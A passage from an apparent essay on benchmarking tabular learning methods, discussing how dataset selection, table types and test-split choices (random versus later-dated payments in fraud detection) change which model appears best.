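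The choice of datasets can change which learning method wins. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) were concerned that most benchmarks have fewer than 100 datasets, so they collected 3,030 for *OmniTabBench*. They found no dominant winner among trees, neural networks and foundation models. Their study predates TabPFN-3 and its successor, which might do better, but a larger and less selective collection may also contain more of the tables on which trees do well.

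Suppose a foundation model wins on 80% of ordinary tables and 40% of grouped ones. It would win 76% of the time on a benchmark where 90% of the tables are ordinary, and 48% of the time on one where only 20% are. Both figures would be correct, but neither could be taken as the model's general ability, because nobody knows how common each kind of table is among the problems people have.

Even among foundation models, which one is best depends on the dataset. *FTFM* (2026) lists TabArena results in which EXAONE has a lower error than TabFM on data about employees' access rights at Amazon (0.1285 against 0.1420) but a higher error on the Bioresponse dataset (0.1185 against 0.1136). This is to be expected, since no learner is best on every problem. Both models could still be better than tuned trees on most of the benchmark's datasets.

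A single fixed network beat tuned methods on most of 51 real datasets, which refutes the claim that a general learner must be inferior on the problems people care about. The general learner doesn't always win, though, as the intensive-care records show. We again have to rely on ordinary induction to judge how far either result extends to new problems.

Even people with the same data can face different problems. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people with the same records of card payments. One wants to find past frauds that investigators missed, so she should test her program on randomly chosen payments from the same period. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he has to test his on payments later than any in the training data. A random test would overstate how well some programs will work for him, and the best program for her may not be the best for him.
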